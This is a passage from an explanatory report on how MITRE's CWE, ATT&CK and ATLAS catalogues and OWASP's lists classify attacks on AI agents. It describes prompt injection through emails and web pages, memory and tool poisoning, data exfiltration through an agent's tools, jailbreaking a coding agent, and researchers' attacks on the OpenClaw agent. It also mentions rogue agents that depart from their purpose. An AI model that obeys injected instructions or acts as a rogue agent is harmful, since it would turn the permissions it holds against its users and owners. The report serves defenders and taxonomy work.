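The view covers agents mainly through an old entry, CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", for which MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term. The entry fits an email agent that can delete customer accounts but only needs to answer questions about deliveries. The agent's owner has given it more privileges than the job requires, and the remedy is the same as for any other program. The entry fits less well if the agent's job is to issue refunds. Such an agent needs the permission, and the danger comes from letting it decide alone when to use it. CWE-250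 is defined by the minimum privilege an operation requires, so an agent with exactly that privilege doesn't have the weakness, even if it makes bad decisions about refunds.

### Telling attacks from weaknesses

A note attached to the view comes closest to an official explanation for the small number of AI entries. In it, MITRE's editors write that they still find it hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make those attacks possible. The AI Working Group has discussed this many times, and according to the note, much of the latest research focuses on attacks or on how AI systems are designed and built.

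CWE makes a basic distinction between a weakness, which is a condition someone can exploit, and an attack, which is what they do to exploit it. MITRE catalogues attack patterns separately, in CAPEC. A developer can't prevent a stranger from sending a hostile email but can change how an agent handles it, so a list for developers should describe what they control.

The editors have had this problem almost from the beginning. In a September draft, MITRE (2007) discussed what to do with entries that described attacks. One option was to refer readers to the matching CAPEC entry and record the associated weaknesses, without trying to add every possible attack to CWE. Some attacks have since gained a weakness entry. In a man-in-the-middle attack, for example, someone secretly intercepts messages between two parties. The corresponding entry, CWE-300, has the clumsier but more useful name "Channel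 Accessible by Non-Endpoint".

Prompt injection is harder to translate. Suppose a hidden line in a customer's email makes the web shop's agent issue a refund. The developer might have made any of these mistakes:

- The program put the email into the prompt without separating it from the instructions (CWE-1427).
- It passed the model's request to the refund system without checking it (CWE-1426).
- The agent had permission to issue refunds but didn't need it (CWE-250).
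- The refund system didn't check whether the request was authorised (CWE-862).
- The agent used the owner's authority on behalf of a stranger (CWE-441, the confused deputy).

Correcting some of these could stop the refund even if the model still obeyed the email. "Prompt injection" is therefore a name for the attack, and knowing that it happened isn't enough to decide which weakness to record, so the editors' difficulty is real. CWE can represent combinations of weaknesses as a chain, in which one leads to another, or a composite, in which several must be present together. Either might describe an agent's failure better than a single label.

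CWE-1427 also shows what can go wrong when editors describe a new attack with an old pattern. "Improper neutralization" implies that proper neutralisation exists, as it does for SQL with the parameterised query. But according to the entry's own description, a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. If so, a developer can follow the advice to validate input and block special markup, and the product may still have the weakness. A more accurate entry might describe the mistake as letting a model that reads untrusted text take consequential actions without an independent check. That would place the weakness in the product's design, where a developer can address it.

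The note on the view partly answers this. Its editors think the lack of separation between instructions and data is less fundamental than many AI researchers believe, because CWE describes insecure behaviour whatever its cause. That is a fair reason to include AI in CWE, but it doesn't help much with remedies. Developers use CWE partly to find a repair, and two products may behave in the same insecure way when only one has a known repair.

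The difficulty also explains less of the delay than one might expect. The AI Working Group still helped finish CWE-1427 within five months of the main submission, and the 452 days before that submission look more like the result of a shortage of people than of a long argument over definitions. The hardware case suggests that the two explanations are connected. Researchers had described Meltdown and Spectre in detail by January 2018, but an attack shows only that a processor leaks. Only people who know how processors work inside can explain which design decision caused the leak. For AI agents, the people with the equivalent knowledge are mostly at the companies that build models and agents.

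### What CWE 5.0 changed

Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, mainly changed the format in which CWE stores its entries. MITRE made major changes to 1,179 entries and left only 259 unchanged.

Several of the changes could make new threats easier to describe. An entry can now record the stage of an AI product's life when a mistake arises, or when someone can detect or prevent it. CWE-1427, for instance, lists training as a stage when the weakness can enter and prompting as a stage when testers can look for it. The older software stages, such as design and implementation, didn't cover mistakes made while training a model.

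Entries can also list their "dimensions", such as the behaviour, resource or technology they concern, and a relation between two entries can record which dimension they differ in. MITRE had long used these dimensions as a rule of thumb for assigning entries to levels. Writing them down should make it easier to see whether a proposed entry is new or just an existing one with "AI" added.

A new relation called "Overlaps" connects weaknesses that partly cover the same ground, which MITRE expects to be uncommon. The editors could use it to add an entry for agents that misuse their credentials and link it to CWE-441, the confused deputy entry, without having to treat one as a special case of the other. Analysts would still have to choose a label, but a researcher counting such flaws could search for both. Version 5.0 didn't change the relations of the prompt injection or confused deputy entries,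 so MITRE hasn't yet used "Overlaps" for either.

In MITRE's comparison of the two versions, many official names have lost the familiar term in brackets. CWE-79 is now "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", without "Cross-site Scripting", and CWE-441 has lost "Confused Deputy". The new names separate weaknesses from attacks more clearly but are harder to remember. MITRE also replaced the word "category" with "grouping", because users kept confusing categories with classes.

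Some of these changes would break software that reads CWE data. MITRE announced them on 3 September and published a draft format for testing. It then released version 4.21 in the old format on the same day as 5.0, so organisations can keep their existing tools for now. However, the old format includes some of the new information only as notes or in reduced form. A scanner that still reads the old format may be unable to use the overlaps or the AI stages, though a person could still read about them.

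Version 5.0 also added 16 weaknesses, and the comparison suggests that none was written specifically for AI or agents. The comparison marks every existing entry whose relations changed. The grouping for AI-specific weaknesses is unmarked, so MITRE put none of the new entries there. A new weakness about agents would probably fall under the entry for prompt injection, command injection, unchecked AI output, unnecessary privileges or the confused deputy, but those entries are unmarked too. The grouping for general weaknesses in AI products is marked. MITRE may have added one of the 16 to it, or may have moved an older entry in or out.

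Many of the changes were in other areas. MITRE describes one new weakness at length, the hardware weakness CWE-1461, and relations changed in eight hardware groupings. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* includes new views based on secure coding guides for Python, Go and industrial controllers. MITRE also deprecated three weaknesses, including "Insecure Temporary File", which combined several different mistakes. Correcting an entry can take far longer than adding one, as this one had been in CWE for most of the list's 20 years.

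### One group for software, hardware and AI

On 3 September 2026 MITRE invited people to join a new Cross-Domain Special Interest Group. The group is meant to unify the earlier efforts for separate domains and to improve how CWE defines and presents weaknesses in software, hardware and AI. Core members are to meet for an hour each month and do further work between meetings. The wider community will be able to comment at a quarterly workshop of about two hours.

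The earlier groups haven't all disappeared. When MITRE released version 5.0 almost two months later, it was still directing readers to the hardware group.

There is a good argument for combining the work. The email agent's unwanted refund could involve an AI-specific weakness, an ordinary authorisation mistake and a badly chosen permission. Separate groups might each describe only their own part. People who know the older entries could also stop an AI group from duplicating them.

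But the specialised groups did much of the detailed work on new entries. The AI group helped with the prompt injection entry, and CWE-1461 took 26 contributors who shared a narrow expertise. An hour a month for every domain leaves little time for such work. The CWE-1461 group was an ad hoc group for a particular level of chip design, and MITRE could set up a similar one for agents.

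## How observed attacks become ATT&CK techniques

CWE's editors have trouble deciding which mistake makes a new attack possible. ATT&CK's editors don't have that problem because ATT&CK lists attacks, but MITRE wants evidence that real attackers use a method before adding it. ATT&CK had no technique for prompt injection until October 2026, almost two years after CWE added an entry for it.

### From an incident report to an entry

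ATT&CK's main part, Enterprise, covers company networks and cloud services. Smaller parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Each part is a table in which every column lists the techniques for one tactic. A technique that serves two tactics appears in both columns.

Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of the same method. For example, Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* divides phishing (T1566) into malicious attachments, malicious links and messages sent through other services. ATT&CK also has entries for groups and campaigns. A group is a set of intrusions that analysts attribute to the same people, such as APT28. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a particular period with common targets and aims, whether or not anyone knows who was responsible. These entries cite public reports, so readers can check the evidence that a group used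 a technique.

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, Enterprise contains 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups and 57 campaigns.

To use a security company's report on a break-in, MITRE's analysts divide the attack into steps and compare each step with the existing techniques. Most steps usually fit one, and the analysts add the report to that technique's entry as another example. Only behaviour that fits no existing technique needs a new one. Outsiders can also propose techniques, but MITRE asks them to get in touch before spending much time on a proposal, because its staff may already be working on the same thing.

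### What the evidence rule gains and costs

MITRE's *Contribute* page rules out hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a lab, and methods that only red teams (people hired to simulate attacks) have used. The FAQ makes an exception for research close to common practice, on the grounds that attackers adopt new techniques quickly. This exception leaves the editors some discretion.

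The rule keeps ATT&CK relevant to defenders. A security team can't build an alarm for every attack researchers have shown to be possible, so it helps to know which methods attackers actually use. According to the abstract of a talk at *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, MITRE's 2025 conference, attackers reuse the same small set of techniques for years. A team that can detect those techniques is probably better protected than one that follows the latest research.

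The drawback is that a technique normally can't be added until an attacker has used it, someone has noticed, and someone has published a report. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, which describes a pilot project for collecting observations directly from defenders, names two biases in published reports. Analysts write about new techniques and new attackers more than about routine methods, and each organisation sees only some kinds of activity.

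The second bias matters a lot for AI. Companies that sell access to language models can watch attackers use their services, and some publish what they find. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), for instance, covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But the owner of a web shop whose email agent issued a few wrong refunds may never find the hidden line that caused them, and has little reason to write a report about it. So MITRE would probably have more evidence of attackers using AI than of attacks on agents, even if both were equally common.

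### SolarWinds

On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had put a backdoor into updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring program. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The intruders then broke further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of US government agencies.

ATT&CK already covered much of this, including tampering with a supplier's software. One method it lacked was forging SAML tokens. Many companies have a central server that checks who a user is and signs a token, which cloud services accept as proof of identity. Intruders who steal the server's signing key can forge tokens for any user without a password or second factor.

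MITRE's entry for the method, T1606.002, has a creation date of 17 December 2020, four days after FireEye's disclosure. MITRE published it in January 2021 as part of version 8.2, along with entries for the malware and the attackers, who were provisionally named UNC2452. Adding entries in a minor version was unusual. According to MITRE's *Version History*, minor versions typically contain corrections and no new content, and the next major release was not due until the end of April. After the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, MITRE merged UNC2452 into its existing entry for APT29.

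The lag is more than three years if counted from the first research. CyberArk, another security company, described forged SAML tokens in November 2017 under the name "Golden SAML". MITRE can work fast once it has good reports of a major attack, but an entry based on CyberArk's research would have given defenders more than two years' warning before the intruders began distributing the backdoor in March 2020.

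Few incidents are handled this way. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* dates the breach's disclosure to late February 2026. MITRE added it to ATT&CK as a campaign on 13 October, more than seven months later and one major release after it first could have. The delay probably did less harm because ATT&CK already listed some of the intruder's methods, such as attacking internet-facing systems (T1190).

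### The large revisions

MITRE has published a major version every April and October since 2021, and before that the schedule was less regular. These releases changed ATT&CK most:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2019 | 6 | Techniques for cloud services |
| 8 July 2020 | 7 | Sub-techniques |
| 27 October 2020 | 8 | PRE-ATT&CK merged into Enterprise |
| 29 April 2021 | 9 | Techniques for containers |
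| 28 October 2025 | 18 | New model for detection |
| 28 April 2026 | 19 | Defense Evasion split in two; techniques for attackers' use of AI |
| 13 October 2026 | 20 | Techniques for prompt injection |

The cloud and container releases extended ATT&CK to systems that companies had already used for years. An intruder with a stolen password can read a company's email in the cloud without touching any of its computers, so a catalogue that covers only Windows, macOS and Linux machines leaves out much of the attack. Containers are packages that hold a program and what it needs to run, and several share one machine's operating system. This makes new methods possible, such as breaking out of a container into the machine underneath, which ATT&CK lists as "Escape to Host" (T1611).

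Some ATT&CK techniques were much broader than others, a problem CWE also has, and sub-techniques addressed this. According to the release notes (MITRE, 2020), MITRE split several specific methods out of "Access Token Manipulation", for example, and created "Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism" to group similar methods.

PRE-ATT&CK was a separate catalogue of what attackers do before they break in. MITRE replaced it with two new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Victims rarely see this stage, so the evidence often has to come from investigators or from companies whose services the attackers used. The change also proved useful for AI, because version 19 puts its two main AI techniques under these tactics.

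Version 18 reorganised the advice on detecting techniques. Most of the significant changes were to the defensive part of ATT&CK (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). MITRE introduced detection strategies, which describe the behaviour to look for, and analytics, which apply a strategy to a particular kind of system. Lex Crumpton of MITRE called this a "complete restructuring" of detections (Beard, *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*, 2025). The aim was to help defenders connect the events in a chain of attacker behaviour.

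The new model probably makes adding a technique more work. Version 19 had 697 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques, 697 detection strategies and 1,758 analytics, so a new entry now seems to need a strategy and two or three analytics. Before an attack on an AI agent could be added, someone would have to work out which logs could reveal it.

### How T1562 became T1685

Defense Evasion was the tactic for avoiding detection, and it had become very large. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the matrix, lists 42 techniques under it and 31 under the next largest tactic. It covered both hiding from security software and switching it off. A company needs to respond to these differently, because its alarms may no longer work once the software is off.

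MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) describe the split into Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for sabotage. As part of the split, MITRE removed the technique "Impair Defenses" (T1562). According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's monitoring software, MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, "Disable or Modify Tools" (T1685), and gave the other sub-techniques new numbers.

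Suppose a bank has written its own alarm for an intruder disabling antivirus software and tagged it T1562.001. The alarm still works after the update, but its tag refers to an entry that no longer exists, so a report on which current techniques the bank can detect may leave it out. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to correct their own. Correcting a T1562.001 tag only requires replacing the number. For other rules under Defense Evasion, someone has to decide whether the rule detects hiding, sabotage, or something that belongs under another tactic.

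The tactic's number causes a less obvious problem. Stealth kept TA0005, the old number for Defense Evasion, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. Elastic's software stores the tactic with each alert, so a search for TA0005 can return Defense Evasion alerts from March and Stealth alerts from May. If the bank compared the two months' counts, it might conclude that fewer attackers were trying to avoid detection, when some alerts were now filed under TA0112. An outdated T1562 is easy to spot because current versions no longer contain it, but TA0005 still looks valid. Giving Stealth a new number too would have been safer.

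Other organisations' documents also depend on these technique numbers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562 Impair Defenses* maps the technique to security controls for financial companies, including one on secure default settings. Anyone using that mapping with a current version of ATT&CK has to translate the number first.

MITRE tried to make the change easier. It announced the split at its October 2025 conference, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, so users had about six months to prepare. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that MITRE also supplied a file matching old entries to new ones. MITRE marks an entry as "revoked" when another replaces it and "deprecated" when nothing does, so software can often find the successor automatically. Bergeron (2025) describes two more tools, one for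 listing the changes between versions and one for editing mappings.

Smaller corrections cause the same kind of work. In April 2025 MITRE merged two sub-techniques about DLLs, the shared code files that Windows programs load. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explain that the two overlapped and that people often confused them. In version 19 MITRE replaced nine techniques for industrial systems, mostly because it had introduced sub-techniques there as well. If MITRE left a confusing entry in place, analysts would go on labelling the same behaviour in different ways. But a new field like AI agents will probably need many such corrections, and every early entry that MITRE later replaces creates work for everyone who adopted it.

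### Attackers who use AI and attacks on AI

MITRE was fairly quick to cover attackers' use of AI in ATT&CK. In February 2024 Microsoft reported that state-backed groups were using language models, and in April MITRE added a sub-technique for obtaining AI tools. Version 19 added "Query Public AI Services" (T1682), for using a chatbot to research targets, and "Generate Content" (T1683), for producing false identities, phishing emails and fake recordings.

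"Generate Content" also covers material that people write by hand. MITRE's description in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* mentions AI as one of several ways to produce the material. This is sensible, because a phishing email does the same thing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and adding an AI version of every technique would make ATT&CK much longer without helping anyone detect an attack.

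A list of techniques can miss what the AI contributed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to analyse attackers' use of AI and found patterns that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or the number of techniques indicates how dangerous an attacker is. This is likely because an agent can carry out many techniques for someone who understands few of them. ATT&CK can list each step, but the list looks the same whether the attack took a skilled team a month or one person with an agent a day.

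MITRE has mostly handled attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, its separate catalogue for them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), for example, based simulated prompt injections against companies' chatbots on ATLAS. ATT&CK version 19 mentioned prompt injection in an entry on invisible characters, as something an attacker might hide in an email. Security teams that wanted to record it in ATT&CK had to improvise. In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small security company, recommended mapping indirect prompt injection to four existing techniques, none of which describes a model following instructions in text from an untrusted source. The four techniques were running commands, phishing, obfuscated files, and taking data from cloud storage.

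Version 20 added "Indirect Prompt Injection" (T1698) and "Direct Prompt Injection" (T1699), both under the tactic Execution. If MITRE followed its own evidence rule, it had by then seen reports of real attackers using them. ATT&CK added these techniques 1,492 days after prompt injection was named, while CWE took 799 days. Placing them under Execution suggests that prompt injection is like running malicious code, much as CWE compares it to command injection. The comparison matters less in ATT&CK, because the tactic describes what the attacker achieved and doesn't imply a particular fix.

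The division between the two catalogues is now less clear. The hidden line in the web shop's email is T1698 in ATT&CK, but it also fits MITRE's ATLAS entry *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001), which covers prompts that reach a model through a separate data source. In July 2026, Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) could combine the catalogues by using ATLAS for techniques native to AI. Since October, prompt injection has been in both, so an analyst who counts incidents by ATT&CK number will miss those that others have recorded only in ATLAS.

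The catalogues also change at different times. ATLAS borrows many of its tactics from ATT&CK, but in July 2026 MITRE still listed Defense Evasion in the ATLAS data, three months after removing it from ATT&CK.

ATT&CK's new entries cover only part of some attacks. For example, an injected instruction might be saved in an agent's memory and affect later sessions. ATT&CK calls this kind of continued access persistence, but its Persistence tactic has no technique specifically for an agent's memory. An analyst could record the injection in ATT&CK and the change to memory in ATLAS, or record both in ATLAS.

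Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. An intruder who persuades a commercial coding agent to ignore its maker's rules and attack someone else is both using AI and manipulating it. "Direct Prompt Injection" doesn't quite fit, because the agent isn't the intended victim and the company under attack never sees the prompt. Only the agent's maker could report the jailbreak, while the victim's logs would contain the commands that followed.

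## How agent threats entered MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

ATT&CK's editors waited for evidence that real attackers were using prompt injection before adding it. ATLAS and OWASP added it sooner because ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI, also accepts attacks that only researchers have carried out, and OWASP's lists started from practitioners' judgement. OWASP ranked it first on its original list for language-model applications in August 2023, less than a year after Simon Willison named it. ATLAS had an entry that October, about a year before CWE and three years before ATT&CK.

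### From threat matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* In one of its case studies, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided which requests for cloud resources to approve. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

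ATT&CK had no category for the main steps of that attack. ATLAS covers them with two tactics of its own: "AI Model Access", for gaining access to the model, and "AI Attack Staging", for preparations such as building the copy. When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it took the other 14 tactics from ATT&CK. MITRE (2021) lists them as imports from version 9.

| Release | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
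|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 | about 170 | 57 |

ATLAS took more than four years to grow from 47 entries to 112, then gained nearly 60 in eight months. The November figures are from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, MITRE's data file (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, and the counts of sub-techniques and case studies come from CyberDefenders. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) still gave the May totals on 19 August, along with 35 mitigations.

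Much of the recent growth came from outside MITRE. According to MITRE's *atlas-data* (2021), anyone can submit a case study, which breaks one attack into a sequence of techniques, and the website checks that the file follows a fixed format. Since 2024 MITRE has also run a project called Secure AI with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), the project helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also made techniques easier to propose and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

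### Three levels of evidence

In September 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique by the evidence behind it:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

For instance, a technique for planting false notes in an agent's memory might be labeled Feasible after an academic paper describes it, Demonstrated after a security company uses it on a commercial agent, and Realized after someone uses it in a theft. The technique keeps the same entry and number throughout.

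ATT&CK normally leaves out techniques at the first two levels. With labels like these, it could have listed forged SAML tokens in 2017, when CyberArk described them, and changed the label after the SolarWinds intrusion. Defenders who care only about current attacks could have filtered the entry out. But one incident is enough for the Realized label, so it doesn't distinguish a technique that one attacker used once from one that criminals use every day.

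### The agent techniques

ATLAS already had some material on agents. In one case study, which Zenity Labs contributed to an earlier release, an outsider manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot so that an employee who asks it for a supplier's bank details gets a fraudulent answer.

The September 2025 ATLAS release added 15 entries on agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says 14 of them came from joint work with MITRE that drew on Zenity's open-source list of attacks. The other covers prompt injections triggered by a later event.

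The 14 entries cover attack steps well beyond the injection itself. An attacker who targets the web shop's email agent might first find out what activates it, which documents it can search and which tools it has ("Discover AI Agent Configuration" and its three sub-techniques). A hidden line in an email could then make the agent save a false note, such as one saying that small refunds need no check, or could change how the agent behaves for the rest of a conversation. ATLAS calls both "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with sub-techniques for memory and for a single thread. An attacker who got into the shop's computer could rewrite a configuration file that several agents share, or take passwords from that file.

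Other entries describe how an attacker gets the agent to fetch private data through its tools or from a store of company documents, including any passwords left in them. In "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", the agent sends the data out through a tool it is allowed to use, such as email. A defender who knows these steps can try to stop the attack at several more points after the model has obeyed the hidden line.

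The first release of 2026 added five more techniques, which Zenity also helped write. In three of them, an attacker collects passwords through an agent's tools, plants false data where the tools will retrieve it, or uses the tools to destroy data. Another, "AI Agent Clickbait", covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click, download or copy something harmful.

The fifth, "AI Service API", differs in that the attacker doesn't have to manipulate any agent. It comes from SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. The technique would have fit equally well in ATT&CK.

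Later entries make finer distinctions. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers attackers who create a malicious tool and offer it to the public, while *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers those who tamper with a harmless tool that an agent already uses, including one it reaches over MCP. The distinction is useful because checking a tool before installing it might stop the first attack but not the second.

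### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on its user's computer and exchange messages through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users can extend it with "skills", packages that other people share on a public registry. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases:

| Date | What researchers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
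| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet | Credentials for connected services and full control of the container the agent ran in |
| 26 January | Shared a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt | A way to run any code on a user's machine |
| 1 February | Built a web page that changed the agent's settings when a user clicked a link | Control of the whole computer |
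| 3 February | Hid instructions in a web page for the agent to read | A lasting channel for sending the agent new commands |

MITRE published the report 15 days after the first case, but took more than seven months to add the Mexican government breach to ATT&CK. It was faster partly because it published before the work was complete. The report lists the mitigation for three of the techniques, including changing an agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". Publishing early still seems reasonable, because someone running OpenClaw could at least close the exposed control page.

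The report gives a CVE identifier for only one case, the malicious link (CVE-2026-25253), which relied on a flaw in particular versions of the software. The poisoned skill didn't need to exploit a software flaw because, in MITRE's description, it could instruct the system to compromise itself. ATLAS can record that kind of attack without anyone having to decide which product was at fault.

Researchers carried out all four attacks, so ATT&CK probably wouldn't have accepted any of them as evidence. MITRE labelled most of the techniques Demonstrated. It labelled a few, such as compromised third-party software, Realized based on evidence from elsewhere.

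Four cases are too few to support some of the report's conclusions. MITRE describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but a technique that applies to one product isn't much use in a general catalogue, and several of those in the report's table, such as "Modify AI Agent Configuration", had been in ATLAS since September. Sundar (2026) wrote in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team had deduced which "chokepoint" techniques adversaries rely on, but the cases only show what researchers chose to try over ten days.

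OpenClaw's maintainers keep their own list of threats to the agent, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which uses ATLAS as its framework and explains how to report new threats.

### How OWASP writes its lists

OWASP publishes short ranked lists to help developers and security teams decide what to deal with first. Its work on agents began with a longer document, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025. It described 15 threats, including memory poisoning, which ATLAS added seven months later.

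OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. In its announcement the next day, OWASP (2025) reported more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. A review board, with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission, had also evaluated the list. The ten entries are:

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
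| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the credentials or permissions an agent holds |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that it shouldn't |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile information distorts the agent's later decisions |
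| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault in one agent spreads to others |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and does harm |

The entries overlap. If a hidden line of text makes the web shop's agent issue a refund, the attacker has hijacked its goal (ASI01), misused its refund tool (ASI02) and exploited the owner's permissions (ASI03). The overlap doesn't matter to a developer working through a checklist, who should consider all three, but it can make incident counts inconsistent because two analysts could file the same refund under different entries.

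The OWASP lists can also include failures that have no attacker. For example, two agents might pass a mistake back and forth until it causes serious damage. This is a cascading failure, but it would be out of place in ATLAS, which catalogs attackers' techniques.

### Adding incident data to the vote

OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its language-model list on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media, the top five risks are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (a system having more freedom to act than it should), supply chain risks, and poisoning of data or models. The other five are unbounded consumption (requests using up a system's budget or computing capacity), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching), and careless handling of a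 model's output. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of imperfect data to outweigh it.

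A simplified example with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose practitioners give one risk 9 out of 10 and the incident data give it 2, while a second risk gets 6 from practitioners and 9 from the data:

`First risk: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25`

`Second risk: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.75`

The first risk ranks higher. With equal weights, the second would win by 7.5 to 5.5.

Prompt injection kept first place on the OWASP list despite what Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as a relatively low number of recorded incidents. Practitioners ranked misinformation fairly low, but it appeared often in the data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a passage in which the project's leaders wrote that they learned more from such disagreements between rankings and data than from the agreements.

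The low count may simply mean that the databases miss most cases, because victims like the web shop's owner have little reason to report them. If so, it was sensible to give the data only a quarter of the weight. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the low count shows defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them.

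Wilson also said that prompt injection had proved harder to prevent than SQL injection, which developers can mostly avoid with enough care, although the two had once seemed comparable. The 2026 edition assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and advises developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when they do. This is close to David C's advice to limit what a confusable deputy can do.

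### Scoring agent vulnerabilities

Most CVE records carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), such as WowStore's 7.5. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard it is to exploit and what damage it allows. Analysts can adjust the score for local conditions, but databases usually publish the base score.

OWASP has a separate system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. It starts with the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if a factor is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The factors include autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions, work with other agents and the ability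 to modify itself. The formulas are:

`Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier`

`AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor`

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial, and 0.67 for strong.

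In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks company information. The CVSS score is 5.8 (Medium). The factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and with no mitigation the final score is 8.9 (High).

Unlike a CVSS base score, this score reflects that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can act on many systems without approval. If most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because fixing the original flaw won't reduce the risk much.

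The final scores are less convincing because they give little help in deciding what to fix first. In eight of the worked examples, CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven of the eight are Critical.

The mitigation factor has the opposite problem. Scores are capped at 10 before mitigation, and strong protection multiplies them by 0.67, so a well-protected agent can never score above 6.7, which is Medium. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 could end up well below that score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. Assessors therefore have to be very careful about what they accept as strong protection. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to revise it using data from organisations that try the system.

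Rating the factors also takes judgement. The public relations agent gets the full mark for self-modification because it reads from the altered database. But under OWASP's scoring guide, that mark is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write or run code. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, which is good advice given how much the scores depend on such judgements.

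### Two ways of keeping a list current

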